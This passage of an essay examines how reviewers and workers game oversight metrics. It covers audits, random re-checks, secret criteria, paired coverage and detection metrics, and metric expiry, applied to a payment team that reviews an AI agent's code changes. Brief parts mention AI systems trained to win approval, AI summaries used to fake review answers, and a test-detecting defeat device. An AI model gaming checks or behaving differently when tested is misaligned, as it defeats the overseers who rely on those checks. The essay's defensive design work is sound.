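*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses the advantage an inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Commitment matters because re-checks look like a waste of time once reviewers behave well, so a manager with a deadline will be tempted to cancel them. Reviewers who expect this have little reason to worry about re-checks. The payment team could let software draw the sample and block the release until the re-check is done. The re-check would then also fall within what *Timely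 inspection and deterrence* calls the critical time, the longest delay after which detecting a violation is still useful. A re-check after release can still lead to a penalty, but by then customers have the faulty refund function.

The condition assumes that reviewers cheat whenever they would gain from it. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) tested this by varying how closely a telemarketing company monitored its staff, without the staff or their supervisors knowing about the experiment. A significant fraction of the staff behaved roughly as the theory predicts, but a substantial proportion did not respond to the monitoring rate at all. Attitudes towards the employer seemed to matter. *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that callers with a below-median attitude towards the company logged 79% more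 bad calls. The attitude isn't necessarily the cause, because people who cheat may come to think badly of their employer to justify it. But if attitude is the cause, raising penalties could reduce the goodwill that keeps other reviewers honest.

### Audited roads in Java

The best field evidence on the threat of a check comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a study of road building in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to use a government grant to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, 283 randomly chosen villages learned that auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public meeting.

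Olken needed a measure of theft that did not come from the auditors. Engineers dug ten small holes in each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken also built four short test roads to measure how much material is normally lost in honest construction. He counted the difference between a village's accounts and the engineers' estimate as missing spending.

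On average, 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual odds of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. A gap of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time. When smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls were included, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9%, a gap that would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The main round of audits came after the engineers had finished measuring, and villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the rest. The threat of an audit therefore probably reduced the losses, rather than anything the auditors corrected. Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost.

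Still, raising the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% removed less than a third of the missing money. The other terms in the deterrence condition help explain why. Auditors found faults in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions were also rare. Olken estimated that an audit cut missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report.

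Some of the corruption may also have shifted to hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the project. Olken leans towards nepotism as the explanation, though project heads who feared the auditors might also have wanted workers they could trust.

Villages with better administrative scores from the auditors tended to have less money missing, so an assessor who reads only records may still learn something. But code review is harder to verify afterward than road building. An auditor can dig up a road to check for gravel, while a sound code change looks the same whether or not somebody read it.

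### Too few re-checks to surprise anyone

Announcing checks in advance sometimes works better than keeping them secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares school tests to police on a road. If drivers know only that a few police are somewhere on the road, the risk of being caught at any given point is so small that they speed everywhere. If the police announce where they will be, drivers at least slow down there. Hidden patrols work better only when there are enough of them to make speeding risky along the whole road. For tests, this means announcing exactly what they will cover when students find learning hard, and staying vague when they find it easy.

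The same reasoning applies to re-checks. Suppose the most the payment team can do to a reviewer is worth 2,000 dollars. With the other numbers unchanged, reviewers will read a change only if the chance of a re-check is above 22%:

| Re-checks per quarter | Secretly spread over all 1,000 changes | Announced for the 200 changes to payment logic |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% chance, so reviewers read none | 25% chance, so reviewers read these 200 |
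| 250 | 25% chance, so reviewers read all 1,000 | Certain, so reviewers read these 200 |

With only 50 re-checks, the team should say where they will fall. With 250, it should keep quiet.

Telling reviewers which code they can safely ignore is uncomfortable, so the team could concentrate its re-checks in time instead. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that police who want to minimise crime may do best with intermittent periods of intense surveillance. The payment team could do all 50 of its re-checks in two or three weeks of the quarter, chosen at random and announced as they begin. Both versions assume that all reviewers skim when it benefits them. If half of them would have read everything anyway, the main thing they learn from an announcement might be that the rest of the code doesn't matter.

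### Rewards that nobody can predict

A team can also hide what earns a reward. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. More recently, Bevan and Hood called for more randomness in how the English health service assesses hospitals. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) works out when such secrecy is worthwhile.

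In their model, an employee has two tasks, the employer can measure both, and only the employee knows which is easier for them. If the employer publishes a pay formula, the employee concentrates on the easier task. Letting employees choose between several published formulas doesn't solve the problem, because a formula that pays enough to get one person to do their harder task overpays anyone who finds that task easy. So the employer commits to tossing a coin to decide which task will pay more, and employees learn the result only after they have done the work. Employees who dislike risk protect themselves by dividing their effort between the tasks.

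For example, a reviewer has ten hours to look for security holes and calculation errors. The team will pay 50 dollars an hour for time spent on only one of the two, and a coin toss afterwards will decide which. Spending all ten hours on one kind earns either 500 dollars or nothing, while spending five on each earns a certain 250 dollars. Both choices average 250 dollars, so a cautious reviewer splits the time. A reviewer who doesn't mind risk, and finds calculation errors slightly easier, will still spend all ten hours on those.

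People who dislike risk want higher pay to accept the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published formula does better than the coin toss if employees have no private knowledge of which task is easier, if risk bothers them too little, or if the employer doesn't much need both tasks done. Vagueness works best when employees only slightly prefer one task to the other, or when they strongly dislike risk and the measures are fairly precise.

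This result is theoretical, and the paper's examples are better evidence of the problem than of the solution. One is that law schools gamed a published ranking by creating jobs for their own graduates. The model also assumes that the employer can measure both tasks. If a coin toss decided whether reviewers were judged on coverage or on the number of comments, they would have a reason to produce plenty of both without reading anything. A coin toss makes more sense for choosing between kinds of planted error, because the team can measure what reviewers find.

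Manheim notes that secret criteria look unfair, damage trust, and make it hard for people to learn from their results. They also tend to leak, because staff infer the rule from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on the figure have a motive to pass it on, as the KPMG partners did with the inspection list. One compromise is to publish the measures but set their weights by a random draw at the end of the quarter. If the team fixes the procedure for the draw beforehand, managers can't choose weights that suit their favourites.

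### Coverage paired with detection

If coverage can rise while checking gets worse, a team can publish a second metric that would fall when this happens. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) recommends several "mutually constraining" measures for overseeing AI, and warns that merging them into one score hides the trade-offs between them.

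Coverage is best reported with the detection rate. In the payment team's original example, the target raised coverage from 60% to 100% while detection fell from 70% to 20%. Averaging the two would have shown a small drop, from 65% to 60%. Multiplying them gives the share of all errors that reviewers find, which fell from 42% to 20%. The report should also include a false-alarm rate, because otherwise reviewers could get a perfect score by rejecting every change.

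Random re-checks could in principle be used to estimate the detection rate, by measuring what share of the errors found by re-checkers the first reviewer had also found. In practice, they would turn up too few errors. If the team re-checks 50 changes and 5% contain an error, there are only two or three errors to find, and collecting 40 would take almost 900 re-checks. The estimate would probably also be too high, because the first reviewer and the re-checker are likely to miss the same subtle errors. Planted errors avoid both problems if they aren't too easy to find.

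Adding metrics doesn't help if people can exploit them all in the same way. In Manheim's example, testing pupils in more subjects does nothing to stop them from cheating. Coverage, comments and review time have this weakness, since a single script could produce all three. No experiment has tested whether pairing coverage with detection makes reviewers more careful. The multitask model gives some reason to expect it, because reviewers have less reason to shift effort away from checking once checking also earns credit. But this works only if the detection figure is hard to fake.

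### Checkers who gain nothing from an approval

Some reviewers who skip a check not only save effort but also benefit from getting the release out on time. If that benefit is worth 100 dollars in bonus or goodwill, the penalty needed to deter them rises from 8,900 to about 53,000 dollars. Assigning the review to someone with no interest in the release date brings the required penalty back down without extra re-checks.

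Mitchell and colleagues recommend this separation for people who oversee AI agents. In the payment team, it would rule out the developer who asked the agent for the change and a manager who gets a bonus for meeting release dates. The strongest evidence for it is the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported far more truthfully after factories could no longer choose or pay them. The re-checks and higher fees also contributed.

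Checkers can be independent only on paper. Two developers may approve each other's changes, and a reviewer in another department may answer to the same executive. Assigning reviewers at random makes it harder to trade approvals. For cases where the person under investigation could bribe the investigator, *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) suggests varying investigators' rewards at random and letting only each investigator know their own, so that nobody else can tell how large a bribe has to be. Ortner and Chassang add that this doesn't always work, and that it depends on what each side already knows.

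The re-checkers also need a reason to do their work. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes a contract that holds monitors accountable even when monitoring takes effort and nobody else can see what they observed. The payment team could do something similar by sending its re-checkers a few changes with planted errors.

An outsider needs longer to understand the code, which is a serious problem when reviewers have only minutes per change. Independent checkers also may not care about finding errors. In another part of the Indonesian study, Olken had hundreds of invitations to project meetings distributed in some villages. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. Only missing wages fell, by 14 to 22 percentage points. Olken's explanation is that workers came to defend their own pay, whereas everyone shared the loss from missing gravel.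 This suggests choosing checkers who suffer from errors, such as the engineers who get woken up when the payment system fails. They would probably reject too many changes, but that is easier to notice than approving too many.

Adding checkers can also lead each one to check less. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that villagers' participation reduced missing spending where no audit was due, but not where an audit was coming. Villagers seem to have left the checking to the auditors, much as two people who sign the same form can each rely on the other to check it.

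### Figures that stay out of pay

Another approach is to stop rewarding the figure. *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (Flory, Leibbrandt and List, 2016) reports an experiment with more than 80 call-centre workers who made over 6,500 calls to donors. Paying them based on their performance relative to colleagues raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage. Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve* describes research by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who found that teachers became more likely to cheat as the rewards for high test scores grew. Some changed answers on pupils' sheets.

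Lowering the stakes has a drawback, because the incentives that encouraged cheating at the call centre also got more work done. It doesn't eliminate surrogation either, because surrogation can occur without a reward.

Manheim suggests using metrics to decide who needs help. A team could find the reviewers who catch the most planted errors and have them coach the others. The danger is that managers may later attach consequences to the figure. Manheim cites a British phonics test that researchers developed to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but that soon became a way to grade schools and teachers. A manager's promise not to use the data protects reviewers little, because the manager will remember the results when a promotion comes up. It would be safer to let a coach see individual results, delete them after a few weeks and give managers only team totals.

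Rewarding people for reaching a minimum puts somewhat less pressure on the figure than rewarding them for scoring as high as possible, but limits tend to become targets. Manheim reports Steven Shorrock's observation that when regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines began scheduling crews as close to the cap as they could.

Low stakes also seem to conflict with random re-checks, which deter nobody if the penalty F is zero. The team can avoid most of the conflict by penalising false statements instead of missed errors. Reviewers would face no penalty for honestly missing a bug or for marking a change "not reviewed", but a large one for claiming to have read a change they never opened. The re-checks would have to examine the review itself, for example by questioning the reviewer. Before accusing anybody, the team would need stronger evidence than a vague answer about last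 week's refund function.

### Expiry dates for metrics

Some metrics work at first and fail later, as people learn how to satisfy them. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco propose that every major framework for evaluating AI should expire unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. Signs of decay include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best performers, and improvements that don't show up in real outcomes. The airport screeners' scores on projected threats showed the first two signs after four years.

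Repeating the same measurement won't reveal the problem. In 2015, American regulators learned that Volkswagen had installed software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over. The cars could have passed that test repeatedly. The payment team would likewise need a different kind of evidence to renew its coverage metric, such as reviewers' results on planted errors of a type they had never met. If these results had worsened while coverage stayed at 100%, the metric would lapse.

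A manager could abuse the rule by letting an embarrassing metric expire and renewing a flattering one. Somebody whose own performance the metric doesn't measure should therefore decide whether to renew it. Gasser and colleagues call for regular independent reviews and for several evaluators with different incentives. Replacing a metric also breaks the trend line, so the team would want to run both metrics side by side for a quarter or two. The team can't retire every metric it distrusts, because the card-industry standard will still require approvals. It can only stop treating those approvals as evidence that somebody read the code.

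These are proposals, and nobody has compared organisations that use expiry dates with ones that don't. Manheim gives a modest reason to think they would help: a new source of data can delay gaming simply because it is new. Manheim also recommends that designers imagine how people will game a metric before introducing it. For a coverage target, designers could probably think of bundling, exemptions and bulk approvals in an afternoon.

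### Which designs address which kind of gaming

Most of these designs address only some forms of gaming, and each leaves a gap that another may have to fill:

| Form of gaming | Designs that address it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approving work unread | Planted errors; surprise questions about a random sample of reviews | An AI summary can supply the answers |
| Exempting or bundling changes to raise coverage | Coverage of all changes, paired with detection; re-checks of exempt changes | A small sample contains few errors |
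| Inventing the results of a check | Random repeat measurements by someone else | Many checks leave nothing to measure again |
| Padding comments, review times or overrides | Keeping these figures out of pay; expiry dates | Managers may use the figures informally |
| Swapping approvals or choosing a lenient checker | Random assignment; pay from a neutral source | Outsiders take longer to understand the work |
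| Preparing for a known inspection | Secret selection of what to inspect; random timing | Lists leak, and staff behave better while inspectors are present |
| Planting easy errors or warning colleagues about them | An independent person who chooses the errors and uses each only once | New errors take hours to prepare |
| Recording fewer defects to stay under a limit | Independent defect counts; no penalty for reporting defects | Defects that everybody misses remain uncounted |
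| Training an AI system to win approval | Checking approvals against an independent detection rate before training on them | Customers can't see what the supplier does with their approvals |
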